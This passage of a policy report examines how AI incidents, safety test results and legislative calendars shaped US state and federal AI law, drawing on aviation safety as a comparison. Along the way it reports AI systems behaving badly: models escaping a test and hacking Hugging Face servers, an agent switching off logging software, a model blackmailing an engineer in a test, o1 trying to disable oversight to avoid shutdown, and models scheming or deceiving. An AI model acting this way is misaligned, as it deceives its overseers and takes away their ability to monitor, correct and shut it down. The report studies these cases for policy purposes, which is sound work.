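| **Signs accumulate rapidly** | SARS in 2003 and most natural disasters: attention rose sharply and then faded | COVID-19: several policy windows opened, and Congress used them mainly for relief |

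A problem can move from one cell of the typology to another, for instance when a virus mutates and cases suddenly multiply. The typology is also limited as a forecasting tool, because DeLeo and colleagues built it around one pandemic that was still under way, and they say that whether policymakers act remains a political question.

Much of the harm that people fear from AI would start in the top right cell. IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with three researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, describes the loss of human control over AI systems as likely to happen gradually. A model might first withhold information and later mislead people, while behaving normally most of the time. The researchers add that customers already encounter some such behaviour in products, and that people often dismiss it as a glitch. There may be no single day when the public discovers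 a problem like this.

A problem that develops slowly leaves time to prepare, but only if someone is counting cases. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes sorting types of AI incident into phases, as epidemiologists do with disease, and sending investigators first to the types that are spreading rapidly or have become common without any remedy. It also recommends tools to flag incidents that go viral although they did little damage. Otherwise, lawmakers could use a rare moment of attention on whichever recent failure was most entertaining.

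### The dispute over AI warning shots

People who expect incidents to bring action point out that governments are better at reacting than at anticipating. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that regulating an abstract risk in advance is politically difficult, but that after an incident lawmakers can "respond to demonstrated failures". Measures that now look impossible, such as mandatory oversight or a pause in development, might then become open to discussion.

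Events in July 2026 gave this view some support. After OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI platform, a former British official called the incident a clear warning shot in Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). The policy institute IAPS used the same phrase in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*. Members of Congress introduced two bills two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), and one of the bills built on a draft from June.

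However, a bill that is introduced may not pass, and Birkland's work suggests that a demonstrated failure is enough to get one passed only in favourable conditions. The *Exxon Valdez* spill and Three Mile Island were both demonstrated failures, but only the spill was followed by major legislation.

Companies may not slow down on their own after an incident either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence in which a disaster harms the leader and the follower equally. Each developer compares its payoff from leading with its payoff from following. A disaster reduces both payoffs by the same amount, so an incident that convinces everyone that a disaster would be worse than they thought doesn't change the pressure to race. A developer that believes its own system is safer than its rival's may even speed up, because it now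 has more to fear from the rival getting there first. This result assumes that everyone suffers equally, and it may not hold if an incident is severe enough to make regulators impose liability or otherwise change the payoffs, which makes lawmakers' response more important.

The sceptics' main example is COVID-19. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), Nate Soares (writing as So8res) doubted that governments would respond well to an AI disaster when they had handled a pandemic so poorly. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, makes a similar case and warns that people might respond minimally or in a way that backfires. It concludes that people need to start mobilising now to make use of any warning that comes.

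A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* objects that one bad government response proves little. It lists cases in which governments did take strong action, including the September 11 attacks, the Year 2000 computer bug, the American programme to secure Soviet weapons and the tracking of asteroids. In some of these cases, governments acted before anything had happened. The examples are useful, but they were unusually easy in one respect, since no industry had a financial interest in leaving the Year 2000 bug unfixed or asteroids untracked.

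Some sceptics argue more narrowly that an event persuades only people who already know how to interpret it. Suppose a real company's AI agent switches off the logging software, as in the 12 trials, and the company later loses thousands of customer records. The company might first blame a faulty update, then a contractor. By the time an auditor identifies the agent as the cause, most of the public has forgotten the story. Even then, one reader may conclude that AI agents need tests before release, and another that the company needed a better IT department.

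*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* raises the concern that degraded information makes people less able to hear such warnings than they once were. The same event can also shock a senator even though an engineer learns almost nothing new from it. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote that developers had long expected an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

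Birkland's earthquake research supports the argument about preparation, but it suggests that a smaller group needs it. He describes natural disasters as "policy without publics", meaning that technical experts drive policy with little involvement from ordinary citizens. California needed engineers who could explain why a hospital had collapsed, and politicians willing to listen to them. Less visible harms must also require more preparation. Many people who could understand an oil slick without training would need help to see why a missing log file is dangerous.

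A third position is that people will dismiss any incident that does no harm. A comment under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* cites an argument by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, prompted by "Sydney", the Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users in 2023. Gwern argues that calling an incident a warning shot is an interpretation, because by definition nothing terrible has happened yet. One person can see a sign of disaster where another sees a minor bug that engineers will soon patch, and nobody can tell from the incident alone who is right.

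This is close to what happened after Three Mile Island, and it fits the conditions well. A patched bug has no victims, and the company that patched it can present itself as responsible and may even gain from the publicity. Lawfare applied the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" to OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face incident, because warnings about how dangerous a product is also advertise how powerful it is. According to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), commentators on the summer 2026 incidents tended either to sound very alarmist or to play the problem down. Anthropic described its own incidents as a misunderstanding with outside testing partners, which resembles ValuJet's explanation.

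But dismissal isn't inevitable. *Hugging Face hack shows why we shouldn't trust AI*, an opinion piece in the conservative Washington Examiner, predicted that "AI doomers" would use the incident to demand more oversight and conceded that they had a point. Views on AI did not yet divide by party as neatly as views on guns do. In mid-September, Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) described Republican and Democratic senators pressing together for a vote. On the same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was elusive and that President Trump still opposed regulation. If views do split along party lines, the patched-bug argument will probably become more accurate, because each party will have a ready explanation for whatever happens next.

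### Monitoring signs of loss of control

IST has proposed a way to track slow-building evidence without waiting for a dramatic incident. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published in February 2026, adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of serious threats. Analysts decide in advance which behaviours would be worrying and then look for documented cases. IST chose seven:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals while appearing to cooperate
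- manipulation of vulnerable users or of the people in charge of the system
- deception
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown
- acquiring money, access or other resources without permission
- pursuing the wrong goal in situations that differ from training
- gradual drift in behaviour after release

A scale from 0 to 5 then combines the evidence. Level 0 means no signs, and Level 1 means signs only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 means isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same behaviour. Level 3 requires a consistent pattern across different uses. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, corrective measures no longer work.

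In August 2026 IST placed that summer's incidents at Level 2. Applying the scale still requires a lot of judgement. One sign of Level 4 is three or more of the seven behaviours in a single case, and IST found three in an incident reported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. If any one sign is enough, that incident belonged at Level 4. If all the signs are required, nobody can declare Level 4 until measurable harm has occurred, and IST's researchers say the ability to change course may be breaking down by then.

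The scale could still give lawmakers milestones, which they lack. DeLeo and colleagues observed that during the pandemic the public paid more attention to milestones, such as the 100,000th death, than to daily counts. A move from Level 2 to Level 3 would be a milestone with a date and a short explanation that a journalist could repeat. The scale could also support Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which has its own definition of a loss-of-control scenario. But a higher number on a think tank's scale doesn't identify a victim or a culprit, and no official has to respond to it. The scale would have more influence if a statute required an agency to publish the level and act when it rose.

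### Laboratory tests without victims

A laboratory test on its own will rarely work as a focusing event. Under Birkland's definition, an event can qualify by revealing harm that may come, even if no one has been hurt. The 12 trials with the logging software would meet that criterion more easily than the others. The developer would probably know about the result long before the public did, no identifiable group would feel threatened by it, and system cards report troubling behaviour too often for one more example to seem rare. The blackmail test in Claude Opus 4's system card was vivid enough for a congressman to quote, but it led to no bill.

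Such a result is better understood as an indicator, and legislators sometimes act on indicators. Avian influenza never became a global pandemic, yet DeLeo and colleagues report that the prospect of one led policymakers to revisit how the government manages health emergencies and who is liable for vaccines. The comparison somewhat overstates how persuasive AI tests are, because people had already died of avian influenza, and public health had established agencies and a large profession to explain why a few cases mattered.

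Warnings from insiders may come closer to Birkland's definition than tests do. In September 2026, Anthropic employees warned that AI could end humanity, and *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) described the alarm that followed. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) relayed a Semafor report that senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill largely because an Anthropic researcher had resigned. A resignation injures nobody, but it happens on a particular day, involves a named person, and reaches Congress and the public at the same time. This one came only weeks after the summer's incidents, so it might have had much less effect in a quieter year.

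A safety test may be most useful to lawmakers after an accident. If a developer has published results showing that its model switches off logging software, it cannot easily claim later that nobody could have foreseen such a failure. Experts may be less surprised by the accident, but blame is easier to assign, and a committee can ask the company what it did after the test. This works only if the testers published the result and someone on the committee's staff remembers it when the hearing begins.

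## Legislative calendars and the state AI laws of 2024 to 2026

Staff who remember a test result can use it only while they can still change a bill. Legislatures set most of the relevant dates months in advance, so a testing group can look them up before deciding when to publish.

### Congress

A Congress begins on 3 January of an odd-numbered year, and bills carry over from its first year to its second. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will expire.

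A bill needs committee time and floor time, and both are scarce. A committee chair can hold only so many hearings and markups in a year. In the Senate, the quickest way to pass a bill is by unanimous consent, under which it passes unless a senator objects. After an objection, the majority leader can still call up the bill, but the procedural votes and debate may take most of a week, and leaders seldom spend that long on a bill that might fail. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. A handful of objections stopped both bills even though a researcher's resignation and several newly disclosed incidents had drawn wide attention to AI.

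Sponsors who can't get floor time often turn to the annual defence bill. The House and Senate armed services committees usually write their versions between late spring and July, and Congress usually passes the final text in December. Sponsors have months to build support for a provision that gets into one version by summer, but one that first appears in November depends on a few negotiators. Reauthorizations offer a similar opening, but only every few years. Congress renewed the Federal Aviation Administration's programmes in 2018 and again in 2024, so an aviation finding from 2019 came about five years before the next renewal.

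After a November election, the old Congress normally returns for a lame-duck session of a few weeks. Bills that haven't passed expire when that Congress ends, so leaders often combine leftover measures into one large bill. This helps a sponsor whose text is already finished and has few opponents, but it leaves little time to draft anything new. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. A federal law takes effect on signature unless it gives another date, although a testing requirement may have little effect until an agency has written the rules for it.

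### California, New York and Illinois

California legislators introduce between 1,900 and 2,600 bills a year by a deadline in February and fewer than 50 after it, according to *A Historic Look at Bill Introductions in the California Legislature* (Micheli, 2026). After the deadline, a legislator can still replace the contents of a bill that is already moving, which people in Sacramento call "gut and amend". A sponsor who has a suitable bill can therefore use a finding that arrives in summer.

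The California Legislature's *2026 Tentative Legislative Calendar* (2026) set deadlines of 20 February for introducing bills and 29 May for passing them in the house where they started. Policy committees in the second house could meet until 2 July. After a month's recess, fiscal committees had until 14 August, members could amend bills on the floor until 21 August, and both houses had to finish by 31 August. The governor had until 30 September to sign or veto bills. Governors often decide late in this period. On the last day, Newsom signed 13 AI bills and vetoed several others that labour groups had backed. Most new California laws take effect on 1 January.

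Some of these dates are firmer than others. The California Budget & Policy Center's *State Budget Process and Legislative Process Key Activities and Deadlines* explains that the state constitution sets the August deadline in election years, with a few exceptions, while legislative leaders choose a September date in other years. Leaders can also waive many of the Legislature's own rules.

New York's legislature meets from January until about mid-June. A bill must normally be in its final form for three days before the vote, unless the governor certifies that it is urgent. Unusually, legislative leaders don't send every bill to the governor as soon as it passes, and they hold many until autumn or December. The governor can use these months to negotiate. If she and the sponsors agree on changes, she signs the bill as passed and the legislature enacts the changes early the next year in a second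 bill called a chapter amendment. A New York bill can therefore change substantially after both houses have passed it.

The Illinois legislature has a February deadline for introducing bills and aims to finish by 31 May. Legislators have a reason to meet that date, because under the state constitution a bill passed later can't take effect before 1 June of the following year unless three-fifths of each house vote for an earlier date. After passing a bill, the legislature has 30 days to send it to the governor, who then has 60 days to act. Legislators return for a short autumn session, mainly to deal with vetoes, but they can pass other bills then too.

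### A finding published in February, June or October

Suppose the testing group publishes its 12 bad trials on 10 February, 1 June or 15 October 2026, and a legislator in each place wants to respond by making testing a legal duty. The table gives the fastest realistic outcome, assuming enough legislators vote for it.

| | 10 February 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 15 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | New bill possible for ten more days. In force 1 January 2027 | Too late for a new bill, but members can amend an existing one until 21 August. In force 1 January 2027 | Session over. New bill from 7 December. In force 1 January 2028 |
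| **New York** | New bill possible, with a vote by June and the governor's decision by December. In force in 2027 | Only a bill close to its final vote can still change. In force in 2027 | The governor can still seek changes to a bill that passed in June. A new bill waits until January and probably takes effect in 2028 |
| **Illinois** | New bill if the deadline has not passed, otherwise an amendment to an existing one. In force 1 January 2027 | Regular session just over. Next chance in the autumn session. In force 1 June 2027, or earlier with a three-fifths vote | Autumn session a few weeks away. In force 1 June 2027, or earlier with a three-fifths vote |
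| **Congress** | New bill, or a provision in the defence bill. In force on signature, perhaps in December 2026 | Amendment to the defence bill in committee or on the floor. In force on signature, perhaps in December 2026 | Only the final defence negotiations or another lame-duck bill. Otherwise a new bill in 2027 |

In California, the wait from publication to a law in force is about 11 months for the February finding, seven for the June finding and more than 14 for the October one. Publishing in October instead of June, four and a half months later, delays the law by a year. In Illinois, June is the worst of the three dates because the legislature has just left, and a June finding has to wait for an autumn session that an October finding can also reach.

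California lawmakers can respond to the October finding outside the regular calendar if the governor calls a special session, but they may then act only on the subjects in his proclamation, as California Globe's *California's Legislative Calendar* explains. The Legislature can also pass an urgency bill, which takes effect at once but needs a two-thirds vote. Both routes require far more political support than an ordinary bill.

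The June finding depends on there being a bill on a related subject whose sponsor will risk it to add the new provision. Without such a bill, the June finding has no advantage over one released in October. The testing group could finish its work in October and withhold the result until the new session, but the public would then not know about a hazard for two months or more, which is hard to justify for better news coverage in Sacramento.

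### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

California has put two AI bills through these rules, both sponsored by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. The first, SB 1047, passed both houses in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the second bill, lists the first bill's provisions. Developers would have had to assess their models for severe risks before release, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have issued guidance and updated the rules. If a model caused deaths or other serious damage, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to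 train it, or 30 percent for a repeat offence.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, a day before his deadline. He objected that it singled out the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" but wanted a law based on empirical analysis of where AI was heading. The same day, his office named the experts who would advise him and announced that he had signed a narrower bill requiring the state's emergency office to expand its work on AI threats to critical infrastructure (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2024).

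In his veto message, the governor presented the problem with SB 1047 as one of evidence, but industry had also strongly opposed the bill. A governor who wanted to satisfy the companies without denying the risk could have written much the same message. His subsequent request for a report is more informative, because it gave supporters of regulation a date to work towards.

### How the expert report changed SB 53

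Wiener returned in early 2025 with a much smaller bill, SB 53. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes the February version as largely a whistleblower bill and says the bill disappointed some safety advocates, who had hoped for reporting or auditing requirements. The bill also included a plan for a public computing cluster. The Senate passed it 37–0 on 28 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

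Newsom's experts published their final report on 17 June, when SB 53 was already in the Assembly. Assembly policy committees had to finish by 18 July, according to the California Legislature's *2025 Tentative Legislative Calendar* (2024). Wiener amended the bill on 8 July, making it much longer. Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said the new provisions drew on the experts' recommendations. The privacy committee heard the bill on 16 July, two days before the deadline.

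The new text required large developers to publish their safety protocols and a report on each new model, and to tell the Attorney General about serious incidents. The committee then proposed amendments to bring in more of the report. They included annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to develop, and a duty to disclose whether the developer could shut a model down. According to the staff analysis, many aspects of the report had gone into the bill. This is good evidence for the second degree of uptake, and changes to a bill's text are rarely documented so closely.

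However, few of the ideas were new. SB 1047 had already included provisions for audits, incident reports, whistleblower protection and safety protocols with redacted copies for the public. Bommasani and colleagues mainly gave these ideas a new source. Wiener could now describe duties that Newsom had vetoed as recommendations from experts Newsom had chosen, even though those experts endorsed no bill. Wiener also thanked the governor for "working with us to refine the legislation" (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025), so some of the credit may belong to private negotiations that would have happened without the report.

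The schedule also helped. Wiener already had a bill that had passed one house without opposition, and the experts' March draft had given him three months to plan. If the final report had appeared in late July, he would have needed a waiver from legislative leaders or had to wait until January 2026. His most useful decision may have been to keep the first bill small while he waited.

Test results also reached the Legislature through this process. Bommasani and colleagues added new results after their March draft and wrote that evidence about weapons risks and loss of control had grown since then. They cited a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. They also cited OpenAI's report that an earlier model, o1, had tried to switch off an oversight mechanism in 5 percent of trials in which it was led to expect a shutdown.

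The committee's July analysis described the blackmail test from the Claude Opus 4 system card, less than two months after Anthropic had published it. Unlike the House committee on China, which had heard about the test in June, this committee had a bill before it and was about to amend it. The analysis used the test only as background, and no clause in the bill can be traced to it. The first analysis said that the model "blackmailed the engineer". By September staff had changed this to say that the model had indicated an intent to do so, possibly because someone had rechecked the claim.

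### What political bargaining changed

For a second hearing on 11 September, staff wrote another analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), listing the changes made since July "to address opposition concerns". The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups had opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it. The table compares SB 1047 with SB 53 before and after these changes.

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53 after the report, summer 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
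|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside audits** | Required | Required every year from 2030 | Optional; developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| **Main financial threshold** | Model cost over $100 million | Company revenue over $100 million | Company revenue over $500 million |
| **Who can change the scope** | A new state board | The Attorney General | The Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
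| **Largest penalty** | 10 percent of training compute cost, 30 percent for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million |
| **Releasing a dangerous model** | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with published reasons | Allowed, with a published summary of the risk assessment |
| **Whistleblowers** | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on serious safety risks |

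Most of the report's general approach survived, including published safety frameworks, incident reports and some protection for whistleblowers. Bargaining removed most of the provisions that would have let outsiders check a company's claims, although Bommasani and colleagues had described their approach as "trust but verify". Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of models used only internally and could send the state confidential summaries instead. One change broadened the bill by lowering its threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

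Wiener last amended the bill on 5 September, the deadline for floor amendments. Staff warned in their analysis that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Legislators waived two procedural rules to keep the bill moving, and the Assembly passed it 59 to 7 on 12 September, according to FastDemocracy. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes 29 to 8. FastDemocracy dates that vote to 13 September, a day after the deadline on the published calendar. Support had been unanimous in May, when the bill required much less of developers.

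Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It took effect on 1 January 2026, only six and a half months after the final report. SB 53 did not meet his main objection to SB 1047, which was that it regulated by size. It still applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties fell on the companies with the largest revenues. He had criticised this approach in 2024 but accepted it in 2025, so SB 53's lighter duties probably mattered more to his decision than his stated concern about size.

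### New York's RAISE Act

New York legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Governor Kathy Hochul didn't sign the act until December. California enacted SB 53 between those dates, so she and the bill's sponsors had another large state's law to refer to as they negotiated.

The final RAISE Act moved close to California's law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, traces the changes. The act uses the same $500 million revenue threshold and figure of 50 deaths, and it adds loss of control to the list of risks. Earlier versions had required outside audits, protected whistleblowers, banned the release of models that posed too high a risk, and covered some cheaper models made by distillation, in which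 developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. The final act has none of these provisions. Legislators probably cut some of them before the June vote and others in the talks with Hochul. In those talks, negotiators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

Supporters kept a few provisions that California's law lacks. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The legislature passed the agreed changes early in 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, about 18 months after the original vote.

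CSIS suggests that SB 53 created a "lock-in effect", in which the first successful text became the benchmark and other bills quickly moved toward it. The legislative calendar may partly explain this. If Hochul had received RAISE in June and had to decide within ten days, she would have had no California law to copy. She might have vetoed the bill or signed something tougher. Advocates who want to influence several states should probably focus most on the first one to enact a law.

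### Audits return in 2026

Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires independent audits of large developers, a provision that California and New York had dropped. The law also places obligations on the auditors. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026 that SB 315 was the first state law to require annual audits of this kind, starting in 2028.

In April 2026, seven months after California removed audits, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because the model could find software vulnerabilities on a large scale. CSIS reports that the White House then briefly considered reviewing the most capable models before release but settled on a voluntary scheme. Illinois legislators were working on their bill that same spring. The timing alone doesn't prove that Mythos changed any votes in Springfield, and Illinois differs from California in other ways, including how many AI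 companies have their headquarters there.

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two California bills on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations that can verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from carrying out certain audits from that date. Neither law restores the general audit duty removed from SB 53. They develop the auditing profession first, which answers the practical objection that there were too few qualified auditors to meet such a duty. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both bills, arguing that California was creating its own standards before national and international ones were finished.

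Both bills dated from 2025 and had carried over into the second year of the session, so legislators already had texts to work with when the incidents of summer 2026 occurred. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, during the Legislature's recess. Members returned on 3 August and could amend bills on the floor until 21 August, so they had less than three weeks to write any lesson from the incident into the text. Events in September came too late for amendments. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, quotes McNerney, who wrote SB 813, on what "we learned" about powerful AI systems "just this week". What he learned that week could have influenced the governor's decision to sign the bill, but it came too late to change the text.

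On the day of the signing, OpenAI endorsed SB 813, AB 1405 and two other California bills in a company post, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Chris Lehane, who runs the company's global affairs, wrote that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the four and had reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities". He didn't say which ones. He also wrote that OpenAI would prefer Congress to require independent assessments but that states should keep acting until it did.

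This is a rare case of a developer citing a technical finding as its reason for changing a lobbying position. But all four bills had already passed the Legislature, so the endorsement could not have won any votes there, and OpenAI gave up little by supporting measures that Newsom was about to sign. The company also had reason to look cooperative after its summer incidents. Still, if the stated reason is even partly true, technical findings can sometimes change what a developer lobbies for.

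### Modest bills and demanding bills

A simpler explanation of these events is that timing hardly mattered, and that modest bills pass because companies can accept them while demanding bills fail whenever they are introduced. The best support for this view is CSIS's comparison of nine frameworks, six of them state bills, through June 2026. CSIS concludes that the heaviest approaches failed to gain traction, while more moderate ones, close to what companies already did, became law. None of the newer state bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes the shutdown duty from SB 1047. The laws that passed may also apply to very few models. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that only three models, from xAI and OpenAI, were above the 10²⁶ threshold in May 2026.

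The two California bills fit this explanation well. They had the same sponsor, went to the same governor and used nearly the same computing threshold, but the demanding bill failed and the modest one passed. Timing explains why SB 53 grew in July 2025 and why it could become law that year, but not why the audits were removed again in September.

Still, the comparison is weaker than it looks. Only one of the six bills, SB 1047, had failed, and it had passed both houses before one governor vetoed it. The bills in Michigan and Massachusetts were still pending. The six bills also aren't independent tests, because CSIS found that many of the same companies, experts and advocacy groups had worked on several of them. Calling the successful bills modest is also partly circular. RAISE was fairly demanding when legislators introduced it and became modest before Hochul signed it, so it could count as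 a demanding bill that failed or a modest bill that passed, depending on the version.

Audits allow a fairer test because legislators proposed roughly the same duty at different times. It failed in California and New York in 2025 but passed in Illinois in 2026, so content alone does not explain the outcomes. By September 2026, OpenAI was publicly supporting SB 315 and the audits in a Massachusetts bill. Companies had evidently become willing to accept more within a year, plausibly because of new capabilities and incidents.

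The two explanations therefore seem to apply over different timescales. At any given moment, industry opposition and the governor's preferences limit how much a bill can demand, and even a well-timed finding will not change that limit. Over a year or two, findings and incidents can raise the limit, and a legislature with a prepared bill can then act before it falls again. Illinois is only one case, and its legislators may have been more willing to regulate. Michigan's bill, which contained a similar audit duty when CSIS reviewed it, could provide a second case. If Michigan drops the duty despite the events of 2026, the explanation based on content will look considerably stronger.

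## Proposals prepared before the event: aviation safety

A legislature can respond quickly to an incident only if someone has already worked out what to do. In AI, that preparation has mostly depended on sponsors such as Wiener, who carried his ideas from one bill to the next. American aviation has a permanent agency for it, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes and keeps a public list of the changes it wants.

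### How the NTSB works

The Board is a federal agency outside the Department of Transportation, so it doesn't answer to the officials who regulate airlines. Its investigators examine wreckage, flight recorders and company files, and they can compel witnesses to hand over evidence. Board members then vote in public on a probable cause, a short statement of why the accident happened. The Board can blame other government agencies. Its statement on the January 2025 collision near Washington began with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and runs air traffic control. According to AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026), the Board faulted the FAA for placing a helicopter route close to a runway approach path.

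The Board also issues numbered recommendations, each a request to a named body for a specific change. A-26-31, for instance, is the 31st aviation recommendation of 2026. According to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, the Board can issue one during an investigation or as part of a general safety study, so it doesn't always have to wait for a crash.

OpenJurist's *49 USC 1135* requires the Secretary of Transportation to say in writing within 90 days whether the department will adopt all, part or none of a Board recommendation. The Board classifies each recommendation as open or closed, rates the response as acceptable or unacceptable, and lists everything in a public database. Its policy allows three to five years for action, according to Progressive Railroading, but the Board can keep a recommendation open longer if the issue is nationally important.

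The Board can't make anyone follow its recommendations. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* counted 1,396 aviation recommendations that the Board had sent to the FAA since 2000. For nearly a quarter of them, the Board had either closed the recommendation with the FAA's response rated unacceptable or replaced it after another crash. Of the 187 still open, it rated the FAA's response unacceptable in about a third.

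Some of those refusals may have been right, since the FAA normally has to compare costs and benefits before it issues a rule, while the Board can make a recommendation without doing so. But the record of each refusal, with its date, is still on file when the next accident happens. Many of the recommendations also stay relevant after airlines replace their fleets, because they concern general practices, such as how pilots notice other aircraft.

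### Colgan Air 3407 and the 1,500-hour rule

On 12 February 2009 a regional airliner, Colgan Air flight 3407, stalled on its approach to Buffalo, New York, and crashed into a house, killing 50 people. The captain had responded to the stall warning by pulling the nose up when he should have lowered it. The National Transportation Safety Board also found that fatigue had probably impaired both pilots and that Colgan hadn't known about all the flight tests the captain had failed.

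The Board had warned about both problems. In 2005 it asked the FAA to make airlines check applicants' failed tests, and fatigue had been on its list of most wanted improvements since 1990. Congress responded to the crash with the Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act, which President Obama signed on 1 August 2010. The act ordered a national database of pilot records, new limits on working hours and better stall training, all of which matched the Board's concerns.

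The act's best-known provision required airline first officers to hold a certificate that normally takes 1,500 hours of flying. Previously, they could start with about 250. The Board had not recommended a higher minimum, and both Colgan pilots had far more than 1,500 hours. The House passed a bill with this requirement in October 2009, almost four months before the Board finished its report.

Regional airlines have opposed the rule ever since. They say it reduces the supply of pilots, and that hours spent towing banners in a small plane do little to prepare someone for an airliner. The main pilots' union and the Colgan families defend it. They point out that for almost 16 years after the crash, no US passenger airline had an accident that killed more than one person. Airlines also changed their training, rest rules and safety management in those years, so this record alone can't show whether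 the rule made flying safer. Both sides also have a financial interest, since a shortage of pilots raises wages. Congress kept the rule when it renewed the FAA's programmes in 2024.

A minimum number of hours is simple enough that the families could explain it to any member of Congress. Several of the Board's more technical requests did less well. In *Oral Testimony before the Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation*, Board chair Jennifer Homendy (2026) said the Board had made 25 recommendations to the FAA after the crash and closed ten of them as unacceptable. Even where Congress adopted the Board's idea, the FAA was slow to apply it. It issued the final rule for the pilot database in 2021, 16 years after the Board first raised the issue.

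### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and in both, a sensor sent false readings to flight-control software, which then repeatedly pushed the nose down.

A Boeing engineer asked colleagues in December 2015 whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The Board and Congress could not have used this warning before the crashes because they didn't know about it. House investigators made the message public in October 2019. In December 2018, between the crashes, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The public didn't know about that estimate either, and the aircraft kept flying.

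Indonesia and Ethiopia led the investigations, and the Board took part because an American company had built the aircraft. In September 2019 the Board sent the FAA seven recommendations, mainly about manufacturers' assumptions on how pilots will react to several alarms at once. Congress included the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in a year-end spending package, which President Trump signed on 27 December 2020.

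Congress cited NTSB recommendations by number when it told the FAA to carry them out, according to a later document in which the NTSB urged Congress to do so again. This is unusually clear evidence that a technical finding reached the text of a law. But the act went well beyond the Board's recommendations. It gave the FAA more control over the Boeing employees who do certification work on its behalf, after congressional investigators had examined problems with that arrangement in detail. Two years later Congress relaxed the act's deadline on cockpit alerts because it threatened to delay two new versions of the MAX.

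AI is more like the MAX case than the other two because developers hold most of the early evidence. A public list of recommendations can't preserve a warning that no one outside the company hears about.

### The 2025 collision near Washington

Aircraft in crowded airspace must carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position. They don't have to carry ADS-B In, which shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft and can sound an alert. On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. Homendy testified that ADS-B In would have alerted the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before the collision and the jet's crew 59 seconds before. The helicopter's crew received no alert, and the jet's crew received one 19.5 seconds before the collision.

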